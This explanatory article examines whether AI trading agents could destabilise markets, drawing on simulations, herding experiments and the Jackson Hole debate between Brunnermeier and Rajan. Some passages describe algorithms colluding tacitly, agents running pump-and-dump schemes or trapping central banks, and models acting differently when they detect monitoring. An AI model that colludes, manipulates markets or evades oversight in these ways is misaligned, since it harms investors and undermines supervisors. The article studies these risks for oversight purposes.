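| 3,000 each (they hold back) | 6p | £180 each |
| 3,000 and 4,500 (one cheats) | 7.5p | £135 and £202.50 |

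If the two speculators trade only once, each does better by buying more than 3,000 shares, and they end up buying 4,000 each. If they trade repeatedly, cheating gains £22.50 once, but if the other speculator then goes back to buying 4,000, the cheat earns £20 less in every later round. After two of those rounds, the cheat has lost more than it gained. Holding back also makes the price less informative, because the price closes only half of the 12-pence gap instead of two-thirds.

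Dou, Goldstein and Ji simulated a market with several speculators who had private information about an asset's value. Other traders bought and sold for unrelated reasons, which added noise to the price, and a market maker set the price after seeing the orders. The speculators were Q-learning algorithms, a simple kind of reinforcement learning. A Q-learning algorithm keeps a score for each action it could take in each situation, and updates the score after each round:

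New score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit this round + γ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how quickly the algorithm learns, and γ sets how much weight it gives future profits. The algorithm usually chooses the action with the highest score but sometimes tries others. The formula has no term for other speculators or for cooperation.

When there is little noise, the algorithms learn to track the price. In the example, an algorithm that expects a rise of 6 pence and observes one of 7.5 can infer that someone bought too much. The algorithms learn to place small orders while prices stay close to what they expect and larger ones after prices deviate, which economists call a price-trigger strategy. The prospect of lower profits later is enough to deter each algorithm from trading too much.

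In a noisy market this can't work, because random price moves of 5 pence would hide the cheat's extra 1.5 pence. The algorithms still trade too cautiously, for a different reason. Suppose α is 0.2, a large order has a score of £160 and a small one £150. The algorithm places the large order, and a random price move causes a loss of £1,000. Leaving out future profits, the new score is 0.8 × £160 − 0.2 × £1,000, or −£72. The algorithm switches to small orders and rarely tries a large one again, so the score for large orders stays too low. Good luck has no such lasting effect, because the algorithm keeps placing the large order and later results correct the score. If every algorithm makes the same mistake, they all trade less and their profits rise as if they had agreed to hold back.

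In some of the simulated markets, the algorithms' profits were almost as high as those of a full cartel. In the example above, each speculator would make close to £180 instead of £160. Prices also became less informative, and liquidity fell.

Collusion of this kind would cost other investors a little on every trade rather than cause the market meltdown in the headlines about Breeden's speech. It could still make a crisis worse by reducing liquidity. Brunnermeier adds that colluding agents could run pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders push up a price and sell to latecomers before it falls. If many small agents did this together, none would be large enough to stand out as the manipulator.

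It is unclear how far these results apply to agents that use an LLM. A Q-learning algorithm starts with no knowledge and plays the same game a great many times. In real markets, conditions change and new traders arrive before anyone has played that many identical rounds. An LLM starts with what it learned from text and follows instructions that it can interpret in different ways. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of AI in simulations. According to Brunnermeier's summary, the Q-learning algorithms coordinated more, while the LLMs behaved more variably and less predictably.

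So the simulations are stronger evidence about trading systems that use reinforcement learning, such as the FMSB's hypothetical bond dealers, than about LLM agents in general. They could become more relevant to LLM agents if firms used reinforcement learning to train LLMs to maximise trading profits. An LLM might also need fewer rounds to learn to hold back, since its training text probably includes explanations of how cartels work.

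### When people can't understand the agents

Brunnermeier presented his paper in August 2026 at the Jackson Hole symposium, an annual meeting of central bankers in Wyoming. Its main idea is "asymmetric understanding", which he distinguishes from asymmetric information. An example of asymmetric information is a used-car seller who knows that the gearbox is faulty when the buyer doesn't. An inspection or a warranty can deal with this because both people know what a gearbox is. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can reliably predict how the other will respond, while the other keeps misreading the first because it has no concepts that explain the first side's actions.

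Brunnermeier's example comes from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that professional commentators took for a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win, and the asymmetry in understanding disappeared once the commentators had worked out why. Unpredictability alone doesn't create such an asymmetry. An erratic program that nobody can follow doesn't understand anything, and two AI traders that can't predict each other are in the same position.

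Not everything unexplained causes this problem. Doctors relied on aspirin for about seventy years before scientists explained in 1971 how it worked. They could do so because its effects stayed the same and it didn't adapt to the people testing it. A trading agent can adapt, so its owner can infer less from a good record about what it will do next.

Investors use prices to work out what other people know, so asymmetric understanding would affect prices. If a share price jumps, a trader who understands how others behave can guess that someone has good news about the company. If AI agents caused the jump for reasons no person can follow, it might equally result from collusion or an error. Human traders who would normally buy after a fall might then hold back for fear of a further fall, and less sophisticated investors might leave the market. Liquidity would drop and price moves would become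 more erratic, even if no agent had a harmful goal.

Central banks would have a similar problem. They influence the economy partly by letting investors anticipate their interest-rate decisions, and they read market prices to learn what investors know. AI agents can study every speech and decision a central bank has published, but the bank would learn less from prices it can't interpret. Brunnermeier fears that traders could use this advantage to trap the bank, for instance by taking on positions so fragile that it had to lend to them or cut interest rates to prevent a crisis. The bank might recognise the trap only afterwards.

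Brunnermeier's main remedy is to split markets in two, with a slow venue for simple orders and a fast one for AI traders. If the fast venue failed, people could still trade on the slow one. The split would reduce liquidity in normal times, because fewer buyers and sellers would meet in each venue. Brunnermeier also wants simpler and stricter rules, since detailed ones give a clever agent more to exploit. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about whether they would rescue a troubled bank, so that no one could count on a rescue. AI agents might work out the pattern from past decisions, so Brunnermeier thinks only real randomness, within limits announced in advance, would keep rescues unpredictable.

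To counter collusion, he suggests requiring firms to use different kinds of AI and making them liable for collusive results, since there may be no messages or intent to prove. He also suggests batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders briefly and executes them all at one price. Together with random timing and less detailed public data, these auctions would make it harder for agents to see who had cheated and punish them quickly, which should help against price-trigger strategies. These measures would do little about algorithms that trade cautiously because of biased learning, since those algorithms aren't punishing anyone, and less detailed data might even make the bias worse.

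Other proposals are harder to carry out. One would give supervisors a more capable model than any available to the public, although private companies build the best ones. Another would require people to approve trades above a certain size, but Brunnermeier concedes that someone who can't understand a trade would approve it blindly. He would also design agents to treat their stated goal as incomplete evidence of what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction. The last proposal is for central banks to test how the financial system would cope if a widely used AI model failed or its supplier withdrew it.

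The paper is a speculative study of an extreme case, and Brunnermeier thinks the benefits of AI probably outweigh the risks. The journalist Ann Saphir reported that the paper had few of the equations usual at Jackson Hole. It doesn't estimate how likely the extreme case is, so it is better read as a list of things to prepare for than as a forecast.

### The case for ordinary controls

Raghuram Rajan, a University of Chicago economist, replied to Brunnermeier at the symposium. In *Discussion of Brunnermeier’s “Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance”*, he asked whether people are easier to understand than AI, or more likely to do what their employers want. Finance already has ways of dealing with people whose motives are unclear. Lenders ask for collateral and margin, which protect them whatever the borrower's reasons for trading. Firms make traders share in losses, and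 supervisors watch the firms. Limits on size and borrowing stop even the cleverest trader from becoming too dangerous.

Rajan also doubted that the contest would be between people and AI, because both sides would use AI. A central bank with its own agents might understand the market better than one without them. Brunnermeier expects traders to keep an advantage even then, but he doesn't measure it.

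Banks have long experience of traders who ignore their instructions. Nick Leeson at Barings, Jérôme Kerviel at Société Générale and Kweku Adoboli at UBS all used deception to break their trading limits. In his talk, Brunnermeier described the rogue trader as a precursor of AI agents, with a narrow interpretation of the task and too little sensitivity to risk. This history is only partly reassuring, because all three banks had controls and still found out too late, and Leeson's losses destroyed Barings.

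In some ways an AI agent is easier to control than Leeson was. A firm can record everything the agent does and run it through the same crisis a thousand times before giving it any money. Separate software can reject an order that is too large without working out why the agent placed it. A rule that no position may lose more than £100,000 in any tested scenario would have blocked the trade that could lose £1 million, but only if the tests included the rare bad day.

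Hall recommended controls of this kind, including a kill switch and simulated markets where an agent trades against others. An agent like Flo could pass a test in calm conditions, so the tests would have to include crises and check whether the agent was making them worse. Firms would have to repeat the tests because further training can erase what a model learned earlier. Hall was cautiously optimistic that developers could train agents to follow the regulators' rule book, using a method Anthropic published in 2022 for training a model to respect written principles. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, he has since called financial markets an obvious testing ground for this work because they already have rules for balancing profit against the public good.

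Hall also wanted firms to check whether an agent valued following the rules or only avoided getting caught. This is difficult if the agent can recognise a test. Some models have changed their behaviour when they detected signs of monitoring, and Brunnermeier concludes that a good test result may then be a weaker guide to how an agent will trade. It is less risky to use neural networks to find trading ideas and simpler, more predictable algorithms to carry them out, which Hall believed firms were already doing in 2024.

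These controls work best against an agent that takes large risks or breaks a clear rule, and are much weaker against collusion. In the example of the two speculators, the colluding agents buy 3,000 shares each instead of 4,000. These smaller orders would pass their owners' risk checks, and because the agents make more money, the owners would have no financial reason to stop them. A supervisor who could see every firm's orders would be more likely to notice the collusion. But to work out how many shares the agents would have bought if they were competing, the supervisor would also need to know what the agents knew about the share's value.

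## The view that AI traders could steady markets

People herd, panic and misjudge prices, so AI trading agents could make markets steadier just by doing these things less. An agent has no savings or career to lose, and it can reread a company's accounts while the share price is falling. If it concludes that others are selling too cheaply, it can buy from them at once, which makes the fall smaller.

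The FPC warned of correlated positions in its 2025 paper, but it also acknowledged that AI could steady markets. According to the Bank of England, AI could get new information into prices faster. It could also help firms manage their risks, so that a fall in prices would force fewer indebted funds to sell. AI might also make market analysis more varied by helping investment managers use data such as social media posts and tailor portfolios to each client. Clients with different portfolios have less reason to sell the same assets at the same time.

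The committee did not measure any of these benefits, but there is experimental evidence that AI traders follow the crowd less than people do.

### The Federal Reserve's herding experiment

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee repeated a classic herding experiment with LLMs in place of people. Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had published the original in 2009. Their subjects were 32 finance professionals in London, who played for real money in groups of eight.

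In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100, with equal odds, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal that is right 70% of the time. A white signal suggests that the asset is worth 100, and a blue one suggests 0. Traders also see the price and all earlier trades. In each round, they state whether they would buy, sell or do nothing with a white signal and with a blue one. A computer then picks one of them to trade and adjusts the price. After eight rounds, everyone in the group has traded once.

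Someone who would buy on white and sell on blue is using the signal, which Hansen and Lee call rational behaviour. Someone who would buy on either colour is ignoring it. That person is herding, which in this experiment means copying others, if most earlier trades were purchases, and trading against the crowd if most were sales.

In the first of two versions that Cipriani and Guarino ran, the price adjusts fully to what each trade reveals. One purchase raises it from 50 to 70, and a second raises it to about 84. A trader with a blue signal should then value the asset at 70 and sell. Herding is never profitable because the price already includes what the earlier buyers knew.

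In the second version, the computer sets the price as if there were only a 15% chance that anything had happened to change the asset's value, so it treats most trades as noise and barely moves the price. Traders with a signal know that something has happened. In one session with LLMs, four purchases and one sale moved the price only to about 62, when even a trader with a blue signal should have valued the asset at 83. At that price, traders could profit by following the herd and buying, whatever their signal.

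Hansen and Lee gave the same task to four LLMs: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Before each decision, they showed each agent its earlier choices and reasoning. The table compares the average of the four models with the professionals.

| Share of decisions | People, price adjusts fully | LLMs, price adjusts fully | People, price adjusts slowly | LLMs, price adjusts slowly |
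|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed either signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herded | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Traded against the crowd | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Ignored the signal when earlier trades were evenly split | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| No trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Did the opposite of both signals | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

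The LLMs used their own information more than the professionals did. The LLMs never herded, and the professionals rarely did. The professionals' herding figures are estimates, because the published results of the original experiment did not include the necessary breakdown. Hansen and Lee (2026) used simulations to fill it in for a revised version of their paper. Most of the difference between people and LLMs came from other behaviour, such as people declining to trade.

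The models behind this average also differed widely. When the price adjusted fully, Llama 3 followed its signals in 98% of decisions and Claude 3.5 in 37%.

The models' explanations suggest that they avoided herding by ignoring other traders' decisions. In 63% of the explanations, the model valued the asset using only its own signal, at 70 for white or 30 for blue. In one session, a run of sales had pushed the price down to 15.52. A model considering a blue signal reasoned that the asset was worth 30 and chose to buy. It should have inferred from the sales that other traders had bad signals too, which would have put the value at about 7. This mistake explains why LLMs sometimes traded against the crowd and why they never herded in the second version, although herding would have been the better choice in 37% of their decisions there.

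### When the models did herd

Trading firms would try to earn that money, so Hansen and Lee imitated the tuning a firm might do by telling the models when herding would be profitable. In the second version, the models then herded in 47% of decisions, up from zero, and followed either signal in 19%, down from 97%. Their average earnings rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the game's currency. Cipriani and Guarino never gave people such hints, so these figures have no human comparison. A firm would also find it hard to give such exact advice in a real market, where nobody knows for certain when the crowd is right.

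Changing the colours of the signals could also make the models herd. Using green for good news and red for bad made little difference, but with those colours reversed, the models followed either signal in only 51% of decisions in the second version. Claude 3.5 made the wrong trade every time, and Llama 3 began to herd. Although the instructions clearly explained what each colour meant, these two models seem to have kept the usual associations. Claude 3.7, the most advanced of the four, was largely unaffected, so newer models may not have this weakness.

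Some changes to the agents' instructions had almost no effect. Hansen and Lee told some agents to act like typical people, driven partly by greed and fear, but those agents still didn't herd. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most LLM traders told to favour popular trading styles still chose a style by its results.

This is reassuring about panic but less so about the diversity of trades. If models largely ignore the personality in their instructions, two funds that give the same LLM different personalities may still get similar trades. Different goals and limits would probably do more to make the trades differ.

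In the revised version, Hansen and Lee also simulated longer markets of 100 trades, with traders who behaved as the LLMs or the people had in the experiment. Prices approached the true value faster with LLM traders than with people, and an even mix of the two also did well. The LLMs that herded when it made sense to had the smallest typical errors in the second version, but their average error never disappeared. In three-quarters of 1,000 simulations, the final price was within 0.13 of the true value. The worst case matters more for financial stability than the typical one, and in that case the price was off by 99.99, almost the largest error possible, because traders had copied one another after a wrong signal.

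### Copying others and reading the same news

Breeden's warning is mostly about agents that react alike to a common signal, but this experiment gave each trader a separate signal. If all the agents had received the same white signal, those that followed it would all have bought, so the behaviour that counts as rational in the table would have produced identical trades.

Sharing a signal also makes a collective mistake more likely. If eight independent signals are each right 70% of the time, more than half of them are wrong only about 6% of the time. If eight agents instead rely on one LLM's interpretation of the news, which is also right 70% of the time, all eight are wrong together 30% of the time. Hansen and Lee acknowledge that traders might use AI to interpret information, which could make their signals more alike.

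In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Haoyang Liu of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas argued that almost all the information available to AI is public, so it is unclear what would count as a private signal for an AI trader in a real market, or as not herding. Liu also pointed out that the human results date from before 2009, and wondered whether the models had learned from finance professionals not to herd. Liu still accepted that AI had not led to more herding in these experiments.

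LLMs herded more than people in a different kind of test. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026), groups of LLMs recommended songs while seeing what others had recommended. Every model moved away from its independent judgement. GPT-5 came close to the human level, while the small model Gemma 3 4B moved more than eight times as far as people had in a similar experiment from 2006. The human comparison is rough because the songs and the task were different. The Federal Reserve experiment gave the models exact odds, whereas a song has no true value to calculate. Investing is somewhere in between, so neither result applies directly to it.

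### How identical traders can correct a price

Even if agents act alike, they can make a market steadier. As the formula for correlated orders showed, identical traders produce a very large total order. That order does harm if it pushes the price away from what the asset is worth, but it can help if it pushes the price back toward that value.

Suppose N traders all know a share's value. Each of them buys β shares for every penny by which the price is below that value, and sells β shares for every penny by which it is above. The price impact, λ, is the number of pence by which buying one share raises the price. If the gap between value and price is G, the traders buy NβG shares between them and raise the price by λNβG:

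New gap = G − λNβG = (1 − λNβ) × G

Suppose a share is worth 110 pence and trades at 100. A hundred traders each buy 50 shares for every penny of the gap, which comes to 50,000 shares in total. In a deep market, where it takes 10,000 shares to move the price by a penny, the price rises to 105. The traders all did the same thing and halved the gap. The same rule has different results in thinner markets.

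| Effect of buying 10,000 shares | λNβ | Gap at the start and after each round |
|---|---|---|
| Price rises 1p | 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 |
| Price rises 3p | 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 |
| Price rises 5p | 2.5 | 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75 |

A negative gap means the price is too high. In the second row, the traders overshoot, but each error is smaller than the last. In the third row, the price goes from 100 to 125, then to 87.5, then to almost 144, although nobody has changed their mind about the value. The gap shrinks as long as λNβ is below 2. λNβ can rise above 2 if liquidity falls or if more traders adopt the rule without adding liquidity.

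The overshooting happens because everyone orders before seeing the new price. If the traders in the thinnest market took turns and each responded to the latest price, they would close about 92% of the gap in one round without overshooting. Real traders would also learn to order less when they expected others to buy. But an agent can't do this well without knowing how many others follow the same rule.

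The example also assumes that the traders are right about the value. If they all wrongly valued the share at 80 pence, they would push the price down to 80 just as efficiently. Simulated markets give mixed evidence on how well LLMs correct prices. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) found that LLM traders reduced pricing errors when their information was accurate. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), LLM traders reached the competitive price less reliably than people.

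### The record of earlier automated trading

Automated trading has a longer record in real markets, though mostly with rule-based algorithms. One measure of its effect is the spread, the gap between the lowest price at which someone can buy a share and the highest price at which they can sell it. If those prices are 101 and 100 pence, an investor who buys and immediately sells loses a penny a share. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011) studied the New York Stock Exchange's automation of its price quotes in 2003 and found that algorithmic trading narrowed spreads, especially for large companies, which made trading cheaper for everyone else.

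Algorithms also corrected prices in currency markets. Suppose £1 buys $1.30 and $1 buys €0.90, so that £1 should buy €1.17. If a dealer sells pounds for €1.16, a trader can buy one, change it into dollars and then into euros, and make a cent. *Rise of the Machines* (Chaboud, Chiquoine and colleagues, 2014) found that such opportunities became less frequent as algorithmic trading grew, mainly because computers traded on them. It also found signs that the algorithms' strategies were highly correlated, but this didn't seem to make the market work worse, "at least not on average".

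*Interactions among high-frequency traders*, a 2015 Bank of England working paper by Benos, Brugler and colleagues, compared the ten largest high-speed trading firms in its data with the ten largest investment banks. It used trades in 20 of the largest UK companies on the London Stock Exchange from September to December 2012, grouped into ten-second intervals. When one high-speed firm bought aggressively, the others tended to buy too, but when a bank did so, the other banks tended to sell.

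Benos and colleagues then checked what happened to prices over the next five minutes. If firms push up a price without good reason, it should fall back as other traders notice. Price moves lasted when the high-speed firms had traded alike but partly reversed when the banks had. The high-speed firms were probably all reacting quickly to the same news. This is real-world evidence that correlated trading can make prices more accurate. However, five minutes is too short to show whether prices were right by the end of the day.

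Researchers have disagreed more about how automated traders behave in a crisis. Benos and colleagues wrote that their results didn't rule out harm in stressed markets, and that testing for it would require data from such periods. A high-speed firm that narrows the spread on a quiet day may stop quoting when prices start to jump. But human dealers can fail in a crisis too, as the New York specialists did in 1987.

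### Why calm markets may be a poor guide

Most of this evidence comes from ordinary trading or laboratory games, whereas Breeden warned about volatility "in stress". AI traders could lower costs and correct small errors for years and still make a crisis worse. Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) argue in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations* that machine learning is poorly suited to crises because crises are rare and each one is different. The Bank of England also thought that AI models might struggle with unprecedented shocks. The Federal Reserve experiment offers a small example, since two of the models failed when reversed colours changed the meaning of a familiar signal.

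Staying calm also doesn't help a trader who has to sell. The LDI funds would have had to sell gilts in 2022 whether people or AI agents were making the decisions. Traders in the Federal Reserve experiment couldn't borrow, face a demand for more margin or run out of money, and they always had someone to trade with. So the experiment can't show whether AI would reduce forced selling. Calm markets can encourage more borrowing, because value-at-risk figures usually fall when prices have been steady, which lets a fund hold more without breaking its limit.

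AI traders could still help in a crisis by buying what others are forced to sell. In the earlier example, where k was 0.5, further selling turned a 2% fall into 4%. If agents bought enough to reduce k to 0.3, the total fall would be about 2.9%. The models' tendency to ignore other people's trades might be useful here. Ignoring them was a mistake in the experiment, where the sales contained real information, but forced sales reveal much less about an asset's value. The agents could buy only if their owners had given them spare cash and risk limits that allowed buying as prices fell.

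## What market experiments show about AI traders acting alike

The arguments for and against AI traders both depend on how often LLM traders make the same decision, and whether prices end up further from an asset's value when they do. These questions need separate evidence because very similar traders can also correct a price, as the earlier example of identical traders showed. The evidence so far comes from simulations, most of them published in 2026, because few AI agents trade in real markets and firms keep their trades private.

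### How alike different models are

Before simulating a market, Ross and colleagues measured how similarly seven LLMs responded to the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between a share's price and its value, the price's recent trend and volatility, and analysts' views. They put each scenario to each model five times and averaged the answers.

Two traders who buy a share because it is priced below its value are alike in a harmless way. The researchers therefore estimated how strongly each model responded to the gap between price and value, and subtracted that part from its orders. The remainder was the model's response to everything else, such as a rising price or a pessimistic analyst. The researchers then calculated how closely these remainders moved together in each of the 21 pairs of models.

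The correlation was higher when the two models in a pair scored higher on general capability tests unrelated to finance. Capability and a shared developer together explained 48% to 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the test, but sharing a developer made no detectable difference. The remainders of a single model had a variance of 0.021, and averaging across any number of models couldn't reduce it below about 0.010. The formula for correlated orders then gives an average correlation of nearly 0.5, so a large group of these models would be about as diverse as two independent traders.

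The 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent comparisons would be, because they come from only seven models and one unusual model is in six of them. Real orders would probably be less correlated than these averages, because averaging five answers removes random differences that would remain if each trader acted on a single answer.

Studies of test questions also find that LLMs behave alike. According to Ross and colleagues, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found roughly 60% agreement on incorrect answers. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, found that more capable models show more of this agreement. Capable models might become alike because they learn the same patterns from overlapping training text, or because developers later train them to give the kinds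 of answers people like.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of that later training in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. In a prediction market, traders bet on the answer to a question, and the price represents the crowd's estimate of the probability. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model from Meta, traded on sets of 50 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect answer.

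The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70. For ten traders, the formula gives 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.7), or about 1.4, which is the source of the often-quoted result that ten AI forecasters are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding copies didn't improve accuracy. Markets with 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, compared with 70% for a single agent.

In preference optimisation, developers show a model pairs of answers and train it to favour the preferred one. Begin and colleagues compared models from before and after this stage. In one model family, the correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a model almost nine times as large. The same training also raised the larger model's accuracy from 68% to 78%.

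The figure of 1.4 is for copies of one model. Across four different models the correlation was 0.40, which would make ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. The finding that a shared developer makes no difference comes from a different comparison. Ross and colleagues compared different models from one company with different models from several, whereas Begin and colleagues compared copies of one model with different models. Together, the results suggest that a fund can become less like its rivals by choosing a different model, but that buying it from another company adds little.

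Giving the ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, also helped, reducing the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without making the market less accurate. The questions may have exaggerated the problem, because they came from a test of common misconceptions, which many LLMs probably learned from the same text. People's errors on such questions would be correlated too, but the experiment didn't compare the models with people.

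### When copies of one model disagree

Copies of one model can also make different choices, even with identical instructions. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues found this when they simulated a run on a mutual fund in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper. The paper is the comparison of Q-learning algorithms and LLMs that Brunnermeier summarised.

The fund has 50 investors, and 30 of them can withdraw early. Anyone who withdraws gets 1. To pay them, the fund has to sell assets at a discount, which costs the investors who stay. If W investors withdraw, each of the others gets:

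Payoff from staying = 2θ × (50 − 1.25W) ÷ (50 − W)

Here θ measures the strength of the economy, from 0 to 1. Suppose it is 0.6.

| Other investors who withdraw | Payoff from staying | Payoff from withdrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.13 | 1 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 29 | 0.79 | 1 |

Staying pays better than withdrawing if fewer than 20 others withdraw, and worse if more than 20 do. Whatever the others do, it is best to withdraw if θ is below 0.5 and to stay if θ is above about 0.77. Between those values, the right choice depends on what the others will do, as in a bank run.

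Each LLM investor was a separate call to R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. All 30 received the same instructions, and the researchers set the model's randomness setting to zero. The investors all made the same choice except in the middle range, where some withdrew and others stayed. Their written reasoning showed that some expected everyone to stay, others expected everyone to leave, some assumed even odds and some prepared for the worst. Tiny numerical differences between calls were enough to start the model on a different line of reasoning.

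The LLM investors reasoned more alike when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of θ. Each then withdrew if its estimate fell below a certain level. In one run, where θ was 0.55 and the estimates were within 0.05 of it, 16 withdrew and 14 stayed because they applied the same reasoning to different estimates.

The Q-learning investors, which learned over 500,000 rounds, acted much more alike. All withdrew when θ was below about 0.56, and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then changed the game so that staying paid in full with probability θ and otherwise paid nothing. This left the average payoff unchanged, and the LLM investors behaved almost exactly as before, but the Q-learning investors now withdrew even when θ was above 0.77.

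They did so because of the same kind of biased learning that made Dou, Goldstein and Ji's algorithms trade too cautiously. Suppose θ is 0.8 and nobody withdraws. Staying then pays 2 four times in five and 0 when there is a default, for an average of 1.6. Each new result has a weight of 10% in the algorithm's score, so five defaults in a row reduce the score for staying from 1.6 to 0.94. Withdrawing pays 1, so the algorithm starts to withdraw. Each withdrawal also lowers the payoff for the investors who stay, which reduces their scores for staying too.

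This is good evidence that the type of AI matters, but it covers only one LLM and a single decision in a fund with no market price. Wording also mattered, as the LLM withdrew less often when Anand and colleagues described the same game without mentioning a fund or investors. The results aren't entirely reassuring about LLMs either, since a supervisor would find it hard to plan for a run whose size depends on small, chance differences in reasoning.

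### How instructions and news change the trades

Owners can make copies of one LLM trade differently by giving them different strategies. In *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, Lopez-Lira (2025) told agents in a simulated stock market to act as different types of trader. Value investors buy shares that look cheap, momentum traders follow recent price trends, and market makers offer both to buy and to sell. Lopez-Lira then varied the share price from 0.1 to 3.5 times the share's value. The value investors tended to buy below the value and sell above it, while the momentum traders responded more to recent prices.

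The agents kept to their strategies even when they lost money. Prices approached the share's value, formed bubbles or reacted too little to news, depending on the mix of strategies. Lopez-Lira still warned that agents built on similar models might respond alike to certain market conditions. Under the paper's example instructions, a trader could not borrow or sell short, so it would never face the forced selling that deepened the falls of 2007 and 2022.

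Personality seems to matter less than strategy. Telling agents to be greedy and fearful had little effect in the Federal Reserve experiment. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* tested a tendency to follow the crowd in 32 agents that traded five US shares at their actual 2024 prices. The tendency clearly increased switching to the majority's trading style in only one of four models, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Telling an agent to feel fear is less specific than telling it to buy when a share's price is below its value, because the agent must still decide how to act on the fear.

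A market with several models can still produce one-sided orders if only some of the models trade. In *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) put 15 agents in each simulated market, five each running small versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The agents had different goals and amounts of money. In one experiment, the agents read that a company was laying off workers, either as plain facts or with added explanation.

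The explanatory version led the Mistral agents to trade on 75% of their opportunities, up from 14%, while the other agents traded less. Mistral agents made up a third of the traders in both cases, but their share of the orders rose from 17.5% to 57%. Across 30 simulated markets, the agents went from 54 more sales than purchases to 55 more purchases than sales.

In another experiment, a company announced that it was issuing new shares. When every agent ran on Mistral, all the orders around the announcement were buy orders, and when every agent ran on Qwen, they were all sell orders. Only 4 of the 30 mixed markets were completely one-sided.

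Li and Bandyopadhyay then tested six new events, each with two versions of the news. Both versions stated the same facts, but one added a favourable and an unfavourable comment. On average, the comments shifted 21% of the trading decisions from some models to others, or 14% in a repeat with different wording. They also cut the number of purchases by more than half. Which models traded more depended on the event and the wording, so a list of the models firms use would be a poor guide to how varied their orders will be.

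The layoff and share-issue experiments can't show what happens to prices, because the researchers supplied so many background orders that the price stayed between 99.5 and 100. The models were also small and old, and larger ones may be less sensitive to wording.

### When similar traders correct prices and when they distort them

To study prices, Ross and colleagues simulated a market for a single share with three kinds of trader. LLM traders received a somewhat inaccurate estimate of the share's value. Noise traders placed random orders. A market maker quoted prices to buy and sell, and adjusted them in response to orders. The share's value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds, and fell to 90 after two-thirds. Each simulation used one model for all the LLM traders: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite.

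The average gap between price and value shrank steadily as LLM traders replaced noise traders. In markets without noise traders, the gap was 1.33 with Gemini, 1.69 with Haiku and 2.10 with Sonnet. Gemini closed the gap fastest because it placed the largest orders in response to a gap of a given size. The earlier example of identical traders showed the same effect.

However, Ross and colleagues also reported that LLM traders increased peak instability, even while they reduced the average error. This is not necessarily a fault, because a price that follows a share's value from 120 to 90 has to fall sharply. The market would look calmer if the price didn't respond to the change in value.

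The researchers then added commentary to the agents' instructions. When the comments were mixed, the LLM traders still improved prices. In a second version, every agent received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25% to 30% too high and telling the agents to trade on a lower figure. If the share was worth 120 and traded at 100, an agent that believed the comments would value it at about 92 to 96 and sell when it should have bought.

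When the comments were misleading, the average pricing error in a market with only LLM traders was five to seven times as large as in one with only noise traders. The share of orders that pushed the price towards the share's value fell from 100% under the mixed comments to 68% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% with Haiku and 42% with Sonnet. Adding more LLM traders made the errors larger because they all read the same comments and made the same mistake.

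The test was extreme because the comments were unanimous, never stopped and told the agents what to do. Noise traders ignore all news, so the comments could not mislead them, but human traders might have believed some of the comments too. The result shows that similar traders can do serious harm when they share a false belief, but it does not show how often AI traders would come to share one.

The market experiment also doesn't prove the claim in the paper's title that better models can create riskier systems. The finding that capable models are more alike came from the test of seven models outside a market. Each market contained copies of a single model, which would have been closely correlated however capable the model was. Sonnet was the most capable of the three models used in the markets and traded in the wrong direction most often, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

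### How many agents it takes to cause a crash

In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) tried to find how many similar agents it takes to crash a market. They first recorded what three newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, did with a holding of 300 shares in 108 situations. The situations differed in how the share price had recently changed, whether the agent had already lost money, and whether it saw a false report that US regulators were investigating the company.

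All three models usually sold after the report. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they almost always sold the whole holding. Without the report, they behaved differently. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had fallen 6% and it had already lost money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired the shares, but sometimes sold if it had lost money on them.

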